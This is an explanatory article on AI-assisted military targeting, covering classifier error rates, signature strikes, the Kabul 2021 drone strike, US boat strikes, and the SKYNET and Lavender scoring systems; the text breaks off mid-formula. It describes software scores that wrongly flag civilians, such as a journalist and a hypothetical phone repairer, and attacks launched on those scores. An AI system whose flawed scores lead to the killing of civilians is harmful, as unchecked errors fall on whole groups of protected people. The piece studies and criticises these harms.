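# Classifier error and demographic targeting in AI-assisted military strikes

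## How surveillance data becomes a strike

A target-generation system is software that uses surveillance data, such as phone records, drone video and satellite images, to propose people, vehicles or buildings as possible targets for attack. Researchers usually class these systems among AI decision-support systems, which filter information, forecast events or recommend actions but leave the decision to a person. An autonomous weapon, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without further human input. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) compare the risks in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. A false identification by an autonomous weapon can kill at once, while one by a decision-support system does harm only if people act on it.

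Much of what the public knows about these systems comes from leaked documents and anonymous officers. Governments dispute parts of it, but nobody disputes that the systems make mistakes. Even if a system doesn't record anyone's ethnicity, sex or occupation, its errors may fall mostly on civilians of one ethnic group, on men, or on people in one trade, without anyone having designed it that way. Explaining how this can happen requires tracing the data from phone to strike.

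### From a phone to a target list

Take an invented man, Idris, who repairs phones in a town that a foreign army is watching. He has never fought for anyone.

An army collects data on people long before it has any reason to suspect them. It intercepts calls and messages, films streets from drones and gathers public posts. The Israeli military, the IDF (2024), says it finds targets in Gaza using satellite and aerial images, intercepted communications, human informants, ground sensors, enemy documents and open-source material. Collection on this scale takes in nearly everyone. Human Rights Watch (2024) described an Israeli system that monitored the evacuation of northern Gaza in October 2023 by tracking more than a million mobile phones, in a territory with about 1.04 million active subscriptions. Officers watched the result on a map of 620 blocks. In May 2024, the group's researchers found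 a file with the same 620 blocks in the source code of a public Israeli military website. It held population figures that matched a ten-year-old census and the surnames of the largest extended families in each block. Human Rights Watch could not establish what the military used the file for, but such a file contains a good deal of information about groups even without a column for ethnicity.

The next step is to link the phone to a person. For Idris, the link is a registration record at the phone company. In *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional walk-through of an AI-assisted attack by the monitoring group Airwars, software likewise uses telecoms data to match an intercepted SIM card to a 30-year-old man. Human Rights Watch considers a phone an unreliable stand-in for its owner, since people in war zones often change numbers and devices. Idris also sells second-hand handsets, sometimes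 with the old SIM card still inside, so his customers' calls can end up in his file.

The army's software then compares that file with the files of people the army already regards as fighters, and scores Idris from 1 to 100 on how closely he resembles them. Officers have set the threshold for flagging a person at 80, and Idris scores 84. He calls many numbers, several of which belong to fighters with broken screens. He changes handsets every week or so, and he belongs to a large neighbourhood chat group that includes a known militant. His work repairing phones would explain all of this, but it isn't recorded in the file.

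Human Rights Watch cites a 2021 book in which Yossi Sariel, the head of an Israeli signals intelligence unit, described a "target machine" that would draw on social connections, shared chat groups and repeated changes of phone or address. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) reports, citing intelligence officers, that an Israeli system of that name scored most of Gaza's residents in this way. The IDF calls Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and denies that it is a list of people eligible for attack.

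A flag is only a suggestion until somebody approves it at the selection stage. Under the IDF's published procedure, an intelligence analyst must examine the evidence independently, an authorised officer must approve the identification, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. No tool may be the sole basis for a target. In the fictional Airwars story, the analyst has three minutes, skips part of the evidence and confirms the score. Neither the written procedure nor the story measures how much checking analysts really do. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) argues from reports on Gaza that the software increasingly takes part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, which can displace human judgement even where a human formally decides. In Idris's case, the analyst sees a score of 84 and a string of calls to known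 fighters, and puts him on the list.

After software flags a man as a member of the enemy force, the army still has to find him. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, points out that older targeting procedures rarely needed this extra step. A soldier who meets a stranger has to judge whether the stranger belongs to the enemy force, while a soldier sent after a named commander has to recognise that one man. Software that flags people from their data makes the first judgement without knowing where anyone is, so the army must then make the second, and either can be wrong. Human Rights Watch judges that neither phone-mast data nor a phone's GPS position is accurate enough on its own to locate a particular person for a precision attack. It also confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool that alerts operators when a marked person's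 phone enters a given place, reportedly often the family home. If a marked man has lent his phone to his sister, the alert can come from her house.

A commander approves the attack and an aircraft bombs the house. Blanchard and Bruun condense published military doctrine into four phases: setting goals, building target lists and choosing the means of attack, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. In practice the phases loop and overlap. Force is used in the third phase, but the decision to use it can originate in any of the first three. By the time the aircraft takes off, people have already made most of the decisions that matter for Idris and his sister, including which signs count as suspicious and where to set the threshold.

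After the attack, the army assesses whether it worked and, sometimes, whom it killed. If the assessors treat the target list as proof, they record anyone they take for Idris as a dead fighter, and the error disappears from the statistics. The quality of this assessment therefore limits what anyone can learn about the earlier stages. Turse (2026) reported in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon had cut key staff who worked on protecting civilians, scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. The Pentagon has acknowledged killing 153 civilians in 2025, according to *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (CBS News, 2026), but that count excludes everyone killed in airstrikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific.

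### Three kinds of software

The software that flagged Idris scores people. The same operations also use two other kinds of software. The three are easy to confuse, but they take in different data and fail in different ways.

| Kind of software | What goes in | What comes out | What it cannot supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring people | Calls, contacts, movements, posts | A number for how closely a person resembles known cases | What the person has done, or why the pattern arose |
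| Detecting objects | Drone, satellite or camera images | A label and a position in the image, such as "truck" or "person" | Who owns the truck, what it carries and for whom |
| Matching faces | A face image and a stored gallery | A similarity score, or a list of likely matches | Whether the matched person belongs on the list |

A scoring system uses signs that someone may be a lawful target. Wolf distinguishes features that make someone a lawful target, such as carrying munitions for an armed group, from features that only tend to accompany them. A soldier's uniform is the second kind, because combatants are targets as members of the enemy forces and the uniform is very good evidence of membership. Many armed groups don't wear uniforms, so a system has to combine several weak signs. In Wolf's hypothetical example with ten signs, someone who shows all ten has a 90 per cent probability of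 being a fighter, and someone who shows nine has a probability of 75 or 80 per cent, depending on which is missing. The result is always a probability, and it depends on how reliably the signs identify fighters among the people the army is actually screening.

The American military's Maven programme began by applying object detectors to drone video. Detectors' labels can sound more informative than they are. In the Airwars story, the detector finds four people loading crates onto trucks and, from their size and gait, labels them military-aged males, a term for men and older boys who look old enough to fight. The label is an estimate of age and sex and does not describe their conduct, but the analyst in the story then concludes that the crates hold weapons.

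A correct face match yields a name. But if the gallery consists of people whom a scoring system has flagged, a correct match to Idris's face only ensures that the attack reaches Idris, whether or not the system was right to flag him. Face matching also has its own threshold. Wolf notes that requiring a closer resemblance reduces false matches but misses more of the people the army is looking for.

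### Who may be attacked

None of these outputs is a legal status, but under international humanitarian law (the law of war), whether an army may attack someone depends on that person's status and conduct. Guidance published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in 2009 defines a civilian in a war between states as anyone who belongs neither to the armed forces nor to a population that spontaneously takes up arms against an invader. In a war against an armed group, it defines a civilian as anyone who belongs neither to the state's forces nor to the group's fighting wing, which consists only of people whose continuous function is to take a direct part in hostilities. Under the guidance, people with this "continuous combat function" may be attacked for as long as they keep it.

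Civilians lose their protection only while they are directly participating in hostilities. The ICRC counts an act as direct participation if it meets all three of these conditions: it is likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure protected people or destroy protected objects; it causes that harm directly; and it is meant to support one side against the other. Travelling to and from the act counts as part of it. Repairing a fighter's phone does not directly cause such harm, so on this reading Idris remains a civilian, however many fighters he calls.

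States differ on which members of an armed group can be targeted. The IDF's procedure treats "persons identified as members of an organized armed group" as targets, along with direct participants in hostilities, and its published summary does not mention a combat function. An accountant for an armed group's military wing would be a civilian by the ICRC's standard but could be a target under a test based only on membership. Two armies could therefore run the same system on the same town and disagree about which flags were mistakes.

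A system that outputs probabilities normally leaves some doubt about a person's status. Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires an attacker who is unsure of someone's status to treat them as a civilian. The United States never joined that treaty, and until 2023 its Law of War Manual rejected any such presumption. The revised manual instructs commanders to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise, and the Department of Defense described this as a legal duty in *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual*. Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, law professors at the US Military Academy, objected in *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), on the blog Articles of War, that the treaty rule applies only once doubt exists, whereas the manual seems to make protection the starting point for every attack. They feared this would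 cause undue hesitation in combat.

The ICRC asks for as much certainty as people can reasonably reach in the circumstances, given the intelligence, the urgency and the harm that a mistake would do. It does not require the certainty of a criminal trial. Nobody has translated this standard into a number, so an officer cannot tell from the law whether 84 out of 100 is enough.

### Counting the errors

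To count a system's errors, one has to suppose that someone knows the truth about everybody in the town. Say the army screens 100,000 adults, of whom 2,000 are fighters it may lawfully attack and 98,000 are protected civilians. The share of fighters, here 2 per cent, is the base rate. With the threshold at 80, suppose the results come out like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
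| Fighters | 1,600 (true positives) | 400 (false negatives) | 2,000 |
| Civilians | 980 (false positives) | 97,020 (true negatives) | 98,000 |
| Total | 2,580 | 97,420 | 100,000 |

Idris is one of the 980 civilians whom the system wrongly flags. The civilian false positive rate is the share of all civilians who are wrongly flagged, which is 980 out of 98,000, or 1 per cent. The false discovery rate is the share of flagged people who are wrongly flagged, which is 980 out of 2,580, or 38 per cent. Both rates count the same 980 people but divide by different totals, and writers often use one name for both. Wolf, for instance, first defines the "rate of false positives" as the rate at which non-targets are wrongly classified as targets, but later uses the phrase to mean that one in a hundred flagged people is wrongly flagged.

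Changing the threshold changes all of these numbers. If officers lower it to 70, the system might catch 1,800 fighters instead of 1,600, but flag 2,940 civilians instead of 980. The civilian false positive rate would rise from 1 to 3 per cent and the false discovery rate from 38 to 62 per cent. The software can't determine whether catching another 200 fighters justifies wrongly flagging another 1,960 civilians, so the people who set the threshold have to decide.

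The error rate can also differ between parts of the town. Suppose that 8,000 of the civilians live in the market quarter, where Idris has his shop, and that 640 of the 980 false positives at the threshold of 80 come from there. The civilian false positive rate is then 8 per cent in the quarter and a little under 0.4 per cent in the rest of the town (340 out of 90,000), while the rate for the whole town is still 1 per cent. If most people in the market quarter belong to one ethnic minority, civilians from that minority are wrongly flagged far more often than their neighbours, a pattern known here as de facto group targeting, whether or not anyone intends it. Even without an entry for ethnicity, the system could produce this pattern from an entry for the district or for the phone masts that serve it.

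## Signature strikes: attacking a pattern instead of a known person

The software in Idris's town compared him with known fighters. Officials made the same kind of comparison by eye before they had such software. From about 2008, the CIA attacked men in the border areas of Pakistan without knowing their names, because drone cameras showed them behaving as it expected militants to behave. Officials called the expected behaviour a signature, and an attack based on it is a signature strike. A personality strike is an attack on an identified person. In a lecture at UCLA, the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller gave as an example the killing of Anwar al-Awlaki, an American-born al-Qaeda preacher, by the United States in Yemen in 2011.

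A personality strike can go wrong because the file on the target is wrong or because someone else is where he was expected to be, but reviewers can check the file. At the CIA, a small group approved or rejected each name on the agency's kill list. PBS quotes one member who had no moral doubts about the work but expected others to second-guess him if the wrong person died. A signature strike has no named target, so reviewers can only judge the pattern.

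### Pakistan and Yemen

American drone strikes increased by 94 per cent in President George W. Bush's last year in office, according to MERIP (2012), a research group on the Middle East, and rose much further under President Barack Obama. The CIA and the military's Joint Special Operations Command each kept its own list of targets. Heller (2013), in *'One Hell of a Killing Machine'*, wrote that the vast majority of American drone attacks had been signature strikes. His announcement of the article, *New Article on the Legality of Signature Strikes* (2012), cites a Reuters report on 500 people killed by drones between 2008 and 2010 whom officials counted as militants. Only 8 per cent were senior or mid-level figures. The others were not necessarily civilians, but the CIA was less likely to know their names.

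The U.S. government never published a list of its signatures, so what is known comes mostly from officials who talked to reporters. Becker and Shane (2012) report in *Secret 'Kill List' Proves a Test of Obama's Principles and Will* that Obama approved strikes in Pakistan on training camps and on suspicious compounds in areas that militants controlled. He was at first reluctant to allow such strikes in Yemen, but later let the military attack people there without knowing their names, provided there was evidence of a threat to the United States. Officials described these criteria as tighter and renamed the attacks "terrorist attack disruption strikes."

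Some State Department officials thought the CIA's criteria were lax and joked that the agency would mistake three men doing jumping jacks for a training camp. Sceptics also pointed out that men loading fertiliser onto a truck could be bomb-makers or farmers.

Large gatherings of armed men could also look suspicious, although many civilians in the region carry guns. On 17 March 2011, American missiles hit such a gathering in Datta Khel, a town in Pakistan's North Waziristan district, and killed about 40 people. Researchers from law clinics at Stanford and New York University interviewed survivors and relatives for *Living Under Drones* (2012). By their account, the men had come to a jirga, a council of elders, to settle a dispute over a chromite mine. Most were elders and government-paid tribal police. About four belonged to a local Taliban group, whose agreement the council needed for any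 settlement to hold. One of the elders had told the local army post about the meeting days in advance.

Anonymous American officials insisted that the dead were terrorists. They said the men were heavily armed, that some were linked to al-Qaeda, and that all were behaving like militants. Pakistan's army chief publicly condemned the attack, saying it had killed peaceful citizens.

The two accounts agree on much of what a drone camera could have filmed, including dozens of men, weapons and a few militants. They disagree about why the men had met, which the video could not have shown. If the survivors are right, the strike was not just bad luck, because any jirga that involves the Taliban will look like this. The elders and tribal police who attend such councils as part of their work are most at risk of being targeted by mistake.

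### Counting the dead

In June 2011, three months after Datta Khel, Obama's counterterrorism adviser John Brennan claimed that the strikes had not caused a single collateral death for nearly a year. Justin Elliott of ProPublica, in an analysis that Common Dreams (2012) reprinted, linked this claim to how the government counted casualties. Becker and Shane had reported, citing several officials, that the administration in effect counted every military-age male in a strike zone as a combatant unless explicit intelligence cleared him after his death. Airwars understood that the Bush administration devised the method.

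Military doctrine does not define "military-age male", according to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. In insecure parts of Afghanistan, soldiers could require a biometric scan of any male between 15 and 70.

Counterterrorism officials told Becker and Shane that the counting method was simple logic, because people in an area of known terrorist activity, or with a senior al-Qaeda member, are probably up to no good. Some CIA officials were troubled by it, and one called it "guilt by association". The White House later denied treating all military-age males near a target as combatants, in a factsheet quoted in Common Dreams' *6 Months After Obama Promised to Divulge More on Drones* (2013). The denial excludes a blanket rule, but Becker and Shane had described a weaker one, a presumption that later evidence could overturn. Someone would have had to look for that evidence,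 often in places where the United States had no investigators.

If the army in Idris's town had wrongly flagged only men, attacked everyone on its list and counted the dead in this way, the false discovery rate in its files would have dropped from 38 per cent to almost nothing.

The most detailed official figures come from secret slides on Operation Haymaker, an American campaign in north-eastern Afghanistan in 2012 and 2013. The Intercept's *Manhunting in the Hindu Kush* analysed the slides, which are part of the leaked Drone Papers. Haymaker used personality strikes, and according to the source who leaked the slides, every mission set out to find one person. Over five months in 2012, the military carried out 27 airstrikes and recorded 155 people as "enemy killed in action". It got the intended person 19 times, a result it called a "jackpot". The slides give airstrikes a success rate of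 70 per cent, which is 19 jackpots divided by 27 missions and does not account for how many other people died.

The table does not show whether the 155 include the 19. If they do, 136 of the 155 dead, or 88 per cent, were not the people the military was looking for. If they don't, the share is 155 of 174, or 89 per cent. Neither figure is a civilian death rate, because some of the others may have been fighters travelling with the target. The military's label doesn't show who was a fighter, because the source said that analysts gave it by default to dead military-age males unless there was evidence against it. The slides don't include the identities of the others, so they can't be used to calculate how many of the dead were civilians. The special operations command in Afghanistan declined to comment because the campaign was classified.

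The same five months included 27 ground raids, which captured 61 people, 13 of them jackpots, and reportedly killed two. Soldiers on a raid can ask people who they are, but after an airstrike the military sometimes struggled to establish whom it had killed. The request to kill a Taliban subcommander called Qari Munib listed confidence as between nine and ten out of ten. The military's summary of the strike recorded one enemy killed, with confirmation that he was Munib still pending. NATO announced Munib's death several days later, but gave a different date for it and attributed it to a joint operation with Afghan forces.

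### When a pattern is enough evidence

Heller's article examines the reported signatures one by one. He argues that even if a state may lawfully use force in another country in self-defence, each killing must still be lawful in itself, under the law of war in an armed conflict and under human rights law outside one. Under the law of war, the attacker doesn't need to know the person's name, and Heller asks whether the pattern is enough evidence that the person is someone an army may attack.

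Planning attacks is one signature he considers adequate. Preparing a specific attack can itself be direct participation, so a man who really fits this description is a lawful target, whoever he is. But planning is hard to prove. A camera can film men talking in a courtyard but not what they are planning, so the attacker also needs an intercepted call or a good informant.

Heller considers another signature, being a military-age male in an area of known terrorist activity, inadequate as a matter of law. It describes only a man's sex, rough age and location, which a fighter can share with a civilian living next door. Better cameras would not help, because the civilian does fit the description. Other signatures, such as groups of armed men travelling towards a conflict, could be adequate with additional evidence, but Heller doubts that the United States would usually have that evidence before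 attacking. He concludes that most of the signature strikes that the law of war permits would violate human rights law, which is stricter.

Even an adequate signature gives the attacker no information about anyone else who is present. Heller accepts a known al-Qaeda compound as a signature, and in January 2015 the CIA attacked one near the Afghan border without knowing which members of the group were inside. The strike killed two hostages, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto. When Obama disclosed their deaths that April, the White House said hundreds of hours of surveillance had shown no sign of the hostages.

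### The case for signature strikes

Michael Hayden, who directed the CIA when signature strikes expanded in 2008, defended them in a 2016 New York Times essay, *To Keep America Safe, Embrace Drone Warfare*. He wrote that the intelligence behind them always came from several sources and had a long history, and that many of the strikes killed important figures whose presence the agency had only suspected. Becker and Shane also reported that signature strikes in Pakistan killed many terrorist suspects even when analysts were not certain they were there. One official told them that al-Qaeda was too secretive and paranoid to let innocent neighbours ride in its trucks.

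A simpler legal argument for signature strikes is that soldiers have always shot at enemies whose names they did not know, and the law of war has never required them to find out. Waiting to identify every recruit in a training camp by name would protect people who are lawful targets.

The legal argument is correct, but those soldiers could usually identify the enemy by uniform, whereas many civilians in Waziristan carried guns, rode in trucks and met in groups. Hayden's argument about the quality of the intelligence is harder to assess because almost all of that intelligence remains secret. A signature strike based on months of surveillance is plausibly much more reliable than one based on a single video feed, but prolonged surveillance can also mislead, as it did in Kabul.

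On 26 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a suicide bomber killed about 180 people at Kabul airport. The US military expected another attack and had intelligence that it would involve a white Toyota Corolla. On 29 August drone operators followed such a car for about eight hours. They saw it stop at a building they associated with Islamic State, pick up and drop off passengers, and take on heavy containers, which they took for explosives. They fired when the driver reached a courtyard, without knowing who he was.

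The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American food charity. He had been giving colleagues lifts, and the containers probably held water for his family. The missile killed him and nine relatives, seven of them children. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at first called the strike "righteous". Reporters at the New York Times then reconstructed Ahmadi's day, and on 17 September the military admitted the strike was a mistake. The Air Force's inspector general reviewed the strike, found no violation of the law, and blamed errors in execution, confirmation bias and poor communication.

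Confirmation bias means interpreting new evidence in light of existing beliefs. Analysts may have felt that eight hours of observation gave them many separate reasons for suspicion, but most of the stops looked suspicious only because they already suspected the car. If the first judgement was wrong, the later ones were likely to be wrong too. An aid worker who picks up colleagues and carries containers around a city is unusually likely to be misread repeatedly in this way.

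### The boat strikes

Since 2 September 2025, the United States has also attacked boats in the Caribbean and eastern Pacific that it accuses of smuggling drugs. Admiral Frank Bradley, who commanded the first attack, told senators in April 2026 that the campaign draws on "the processes perfected over the last 25 years of persona targeting" (The Intercept, *Top Pentagon Official Admits Boat Strike May Have Killed Victims*, 2026). Sarah Yager, a former adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, replied that nobody had ever perfected persona targeting.

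The first attack killed 11 people, whom President Donald Trump called positively identified members of the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua. A week later, Defense Department officials briefed congressional staff. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, complained that the officials had offered no positive identification of the crew. Three people familiar with the briefing confirmed this to Bertrand and Cohen (*Senior Democrat says Pentagon didn't present conclusive evidence*).

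After another briefing on 30 October, Representative Sara Jacobs told The Intercept (2025) that officials had admitted not knowing the identities of everyone they had killed. She said they did not think they needed to identify people positively, only to show a connection to a "designated terrorist organisation" or an affiliate. According to *Killing Spree*, a report by Isacson and Walsh for the Washington Office on Latin America, an advocacy group that opposes the strikes, she also said the connection could be as much as "three hops away".

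In December 2025 the Pentagon's press secretary, Kingsley Wilson, said publicly that intelligence "absolutely confirms who these people are", as quoted in The Intercept's *Pentagon Claims It "Absolutely" Knows Who It Killed in Boat Strikes* (2025). Bradley reportedly told lawmakers that intelligence officials had verified the identities of all 11. But in later classified briefings, two officials who attended said, the military described one of the 11 as a member of a designated organisation and the other ten as affiliates. Both officials had the impression that little more than a conversation with a member could make someone an affiliate. Asked whether some of the 11 might have been victims of human trafficking, Rear Admiral Brian Bennett answered "They could be", two people at that briefing told The Intercept. Southern Command, which runs the campaign, maintains that everyone killed was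 an affiliated member of a designated organisation and was carrying illicit cargo.

Both positions could be consistent if "who these people are" means which category officials have put them in. On that reading, the boat strikes are signature strikes in substance, even where the military knows one or two names. The written criteria support this reading. Isacson and Walsh cite a Washington Post report that the order behind the campaign requires only "reasonable certainty" that the adult males aboard are members or affiliates. The Obama administration required "near certainty" for drone strikes. Senator Tim Kaine disclosed in June 2026 that evidence of drugs on board is not among the three targeting criteria, which remain secret.

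Coast Guard stops give a rough idea of how well officials can pick out drug boats. Between September 2024 and early October 2025 the Coast Guard stopped 212 boats heading for the United States on suspicion of smuggling. The people on 41 of those boats, who survived, were carrying no contraband. The false discovery rate was therefore 19 per cent, for boats rather than people. It may be a little too high, since crews sometimes throw their cargo overboard. It also may not apply to the strikes, because outsiders can't tell whether the military chooses boats more carefully than the Coast Guard does. Secretary of State Marco Rubio has said that commanders call off attacks when they have doubts. *US military strikes on alleged drug vessels have killed at least 249* (Rios, Schmitz and Stiles, 2026) counts 81 vessels. If the rate did apply, about 16 of them would have carried no drugs.

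The number of people on the first boat should have counted against striking it. William Baumgartner, a retired Coast Guard admiral, called the 11 people aboard an obvious red flag, because drug crews usually number two or three and boats on that route also carry passengers. American forces rescued three survivors of other strikes and soon released them, and nobody has charged them with a crime. Representative Adam Smith said he had told his briefers that they seemed to need less evidence to kill someone than to hold them.

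The boat strikes have a more basic problem under Heller's test. The Justice Department argues that the United States is in an armed conflict with the cartels and that drugs are lawful targets because they pay for the cartels' operations. But UN special rapporteur Ben Saul has pointed out that these groups pursue profit rather than political goals. If there is no armed conflict, the crews are criminal suspects, and the law of war gives no right to kill them. Even in an armed conflict, carrying cocaine for sale would not normally meet the ICRC's conditions for direct participation. A signature that correctly identified every drug boat could therefore still fail to identify any lawful targets.

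As of early December 2026, the campaign continues, though more slowly than in late 2025. An attack on 5 December killed two people and brought the death toll to at least 248, according to AP's *US military kills two in strike on alleged drug boat in Caribbean* (2026). Rios and colleagues had already counted 249 deaths before that attack. The military offered no evidence that the boat was carrying drugs. Ecuadorian fishermen who survived a strike are suing the administration, as are relatives of two Trinidadian men whose families say they were on their way home from work in Venezuela.

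It is not public whether software helps choose the boats. According to the newsletter writer theiceman, in *Why won't the Pentagon say if it's using AI*, a product sheet from the software company Palantir lists Southern Command among the users of Maven, which can detect small vessels. Even if Southern Command uses Maven to find boats, that would not mean the software helps decide which ones to attack.

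### A classifier written by hand

A signature works like a simple classifier. It sorts people into those who fit and those who don't, using a few observations such as age, sex, weapons and location. People choose the observations and the cut-off by judgement instead of computing them from data. The mistakes are spread unevenly over the population. Suppose a district has five bomb-makers and 500 farmers, all of whom load fertiliser onto trucks, and nobody else does. A rule that flags everyone who loads fertiliser will flag every bomb-maker, along with 100 farmers for each one, but no teachers or shopkeepers.

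Software such as SKYNET, an American programme that scored phone users in Pakistan, can weigh far more signs than an analyst can and may well make fewer mistakes overall, but it doesn't remove this kind of error. It also makes Heller's method harder to apply. Lawyers can ask whether "armed men in a truck" is good enough evidence that someone is a fighter because the signature is short and in plain words. Idris's score of 84 may combine hundreds of signs, and no one has written down the pattern he is supposed to fit.

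## Scoring whole populations: SKYNET and Lavender

Engineers can give software the records of people they already regard as fighters, and it computes what sets those records apart from everyone else's. Nobody has to specify the pattern in advance. The two best-documented systems of this kind are SKYNET, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) used to search Pakistani phone records, and Lavender, which Israeli officers say their military used to mark people in Gaza for attack. Leaked slides explain how SKYNET worked but not what the agency did with the results. Officers have described how they used Lavender, but outsiders have to infer most of its design.

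### SKYNET's search for couriers

The Intercept (2015) reported on two NSA presentations leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor. One of them, *SKYNET* (2012), described a search for couriers who worked for al-Qaeda's senior leaders and could lead the agency to them. The CIA had located Osama bin Laden by tracking a courier through his calling patterns.

The analysts began with seven pairs of identifiers, each a phone number and a SIM card's identity number, that they attributed to known couriers. To find other phones that "behave similarly", they searched about 55 million identifiers, which the NSA calls selectors. These were all the selectors it had seen in Pakistan that had not left Pakistan and Afghanistan. Selectors do not correspond exactly to people, since one man may use several SIM cards and a family may share one. The analysts also chose not to trace contacts outwards from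 the couriers' calls, so a man could score highly without ever having called a suspect.

The software computed 80 features for each selector from the phone records. One was the number of different phone masts the selector had used, which was higher for couriers because they travelled more. Another was the average number of incoming calls per day. NSA staff listed further signs in the companion presentation, also among The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) documents. They looked for people who went from Peshawar to Faisalabad or Lahore and back within a month, or who travelled to or from Peshawar every other Sunday. Other signs were phones that only received calls or were often off, frequent changes of handset or SIM card, visits to airports and overnight trips.

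The analysts first averaged the couriers' features into one typical courier and measured how much each phone's features differed from this average. This worked poorly, and even worse when they tested it only on phones that had stayed in the region. They then tried a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree sorts phones by a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a phone used more than 30 masts in a month. The software builds each tree from a different random part of the data. A phone's score is in effect the share of trees that class it as a courier's.

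To test the forest, the analysts held out one courier pair at a time, trained on the other six and on 100,000 randomly chosen Pakistani selectors, and checked whether the forest could pick out the missing pair. It did far better than the average-courier profile had, with a reported false alarm rate of 0.18 per cent at a threshold that missed half the couriers. But seven examples are very few for a model with 80 features. It is also unclear whether the seven pairs belonged to unrelated people. If some of them worked the same route, the test mainly measured whether the forest could recognise another member of a network in its training data.

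The analysts needed more examples, so they searched a collection of intelligence reports for the word "courier", took the mobile numbers from the results and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. After adding these numbers to the training data, they ran the forest on all 55 million selectors and reported that it had found many new ones "with interesting travel patterns". This finding is partly circular, because they had chosen the extra examples for their travel, and a model trained on them would naturally pick out more people who travelled the same way.

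The analysts also checked how many of the top 500 selectors the NSA was already watching. They found 21, where a random draw would have produced fewer than one, and concluded that they were on the right track. The comparison shows that the forest's ranking was far from random, but it measures agreement with the NSA's earlier suspicions. One of the highest scores shows why that is a weak test.

The highest-scoring selector that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief. The analysts gave Zaidan his own slide, with his photograph and his number on a terrorism watch list. They described him as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, and also noted that he worked for Al Jazeera. Zaidan "absolutely" denied belonging to either organisation. He had interviewed bin Laden several times and had received tapes from him. Peter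 Bergen, a journalist who had also interviewed bin Laden, told The Intercept that by this standard any reporter who had spent time with al-Qaeda would be suspect.

A reporter who meets al-Qaeda's leaders has to travel and use phones much as a courier does. Nothing on the slide suggests that the analysts considered this explanation, although "works for Al Jazeera" was one of the few facts on it. Because Zaidan already had a watch-list number, The Intercept concluded that the government had suspected him before SKYNET scored him. The score therefore seemed to confirm an existing suspicion, and an analyst may have mistaken it for independent evidence. Other high scorers on the visible part of the list included members of Pakistan's own intelligence service and someone the NSA identified only as "Sikh Extremist".

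Monitoring Zaidan's phone might still have been useful, whether or not he belonged to al-Qaeda. Bin Laden thought so, and warned in May 2010 that journalists, Zaidan in particular, might be under observation without knowing it. A score can be good enough for choosing whose phone to monitor but useless for deciding whom to attack, so it matters greatly which of the two the NSA wanted it for.

### Did SKYNET choose people to kill?

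In February 2016, Christian Grothoff and J.M. Porup argued in the technology magazine Ars Technica that the programme might have wrongly labelled thousands of people in Pakistan as terrorists, and that some might have died as a result. Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* summarises their case. American drones had killed between 2,500 and 4,000 people since 2004. The US government counted most of them as "extremists", but they may have been innocent. Patrick Ball, a statistician who documents human rights abuses, told the magazine the NSA's methods were "ridiculously optimistic" because of a flaw in how it had trained the algorithm. *Probabilistic mistakes kill (possibly many innocents)* (2016), a comment on a University of Milan website, reports that he also used the words "completely bullshit".

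Martin Robbins replied in the Guardian that this was a fairly normal way to sift through a lot of data. He said the slides described an experiment for producing leads, and that there was no proof the results had been used in any strikes. Gerwitz (2016), in *Bureaucratic Agency*, welcomed the reply and thought the Ars Technica headline was sensational.

The slides mostly support Robbins. NSA staff called SKYNET a "collaborative cloud research effort" involving five organisations, with MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Harvard as partners. In June 2012 the courier team still described its results as preliminary. The companion presentation lists "courier machine learning models" among many analytic tools, and a "human in the loop" evaluates the travel reports and sets priorities. The "tasked" selectors in the courier slides are phones under surveillance. The count of drone deaths begins eight years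 before the courier slides, so the classifier cannot have chosen many of the people in it. Zaidan, despite his high score, was alive and still running his bureau in 2015.

On the other side, Hayden, a former director of both the NSA and the CIA, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", meaning records of calls and locations without their content. The Intercept reported that other Snowden documents showed metadata often helped to identify drone targets. The NSA declined to answer detailed questions about SKYNET and what it did with the people the programme identified. A later version may therefore have contributed to strikes. The stronger claim requires that the NSA put the classifier into regular use and passed its results to whoever drew up strike lists, and that they accepted those results without much other evidence. The public record documents none of these steps.

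### Learning without confirmed civilians

The courier team had no list of Pakistanis known not to be couriers, so it assumed that the 100,000 random selectors were innocent. This causes little error when the group is rare, because a random sample will contain few couriers or none. The assumption is risky if the people the army is looking for are more common, or if the examples it starts with are unrepresentative.

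Positive-unlabelled learning means training a classifier on known positive cases and many unlabelled ones, with no confirmed negatives. Human Rights Watch believes Lavender works this way, based on a February 2023 lecture by the head of artificial intelligence at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. The officer described a tool "for finding new terrorists", first used in Gaza in 2021, that compares people's surveillance data with data on suspected militants. Human Rights Watch thinks the tool was either Lavender or another system with the same underlying technology.

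The method's weakness is easiest to see in Idris's town, which has 2,000 fighters among 100,000 adults. Suppose the army has files on 200 of the fighters. The other 99,800 people are unlabelled, and 1,800 of them are fighters too. If engineers train a classifier to separate the 200 from everyone else, its output is not the probability that someone is a fighter. It is the probability that the army already has a file on them. As long as the files contain only fighters, the two are related like this for a person with features *x*:

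P(on file | *x*) = P(fighter | *x*) × P(on file | fighter, *x*)

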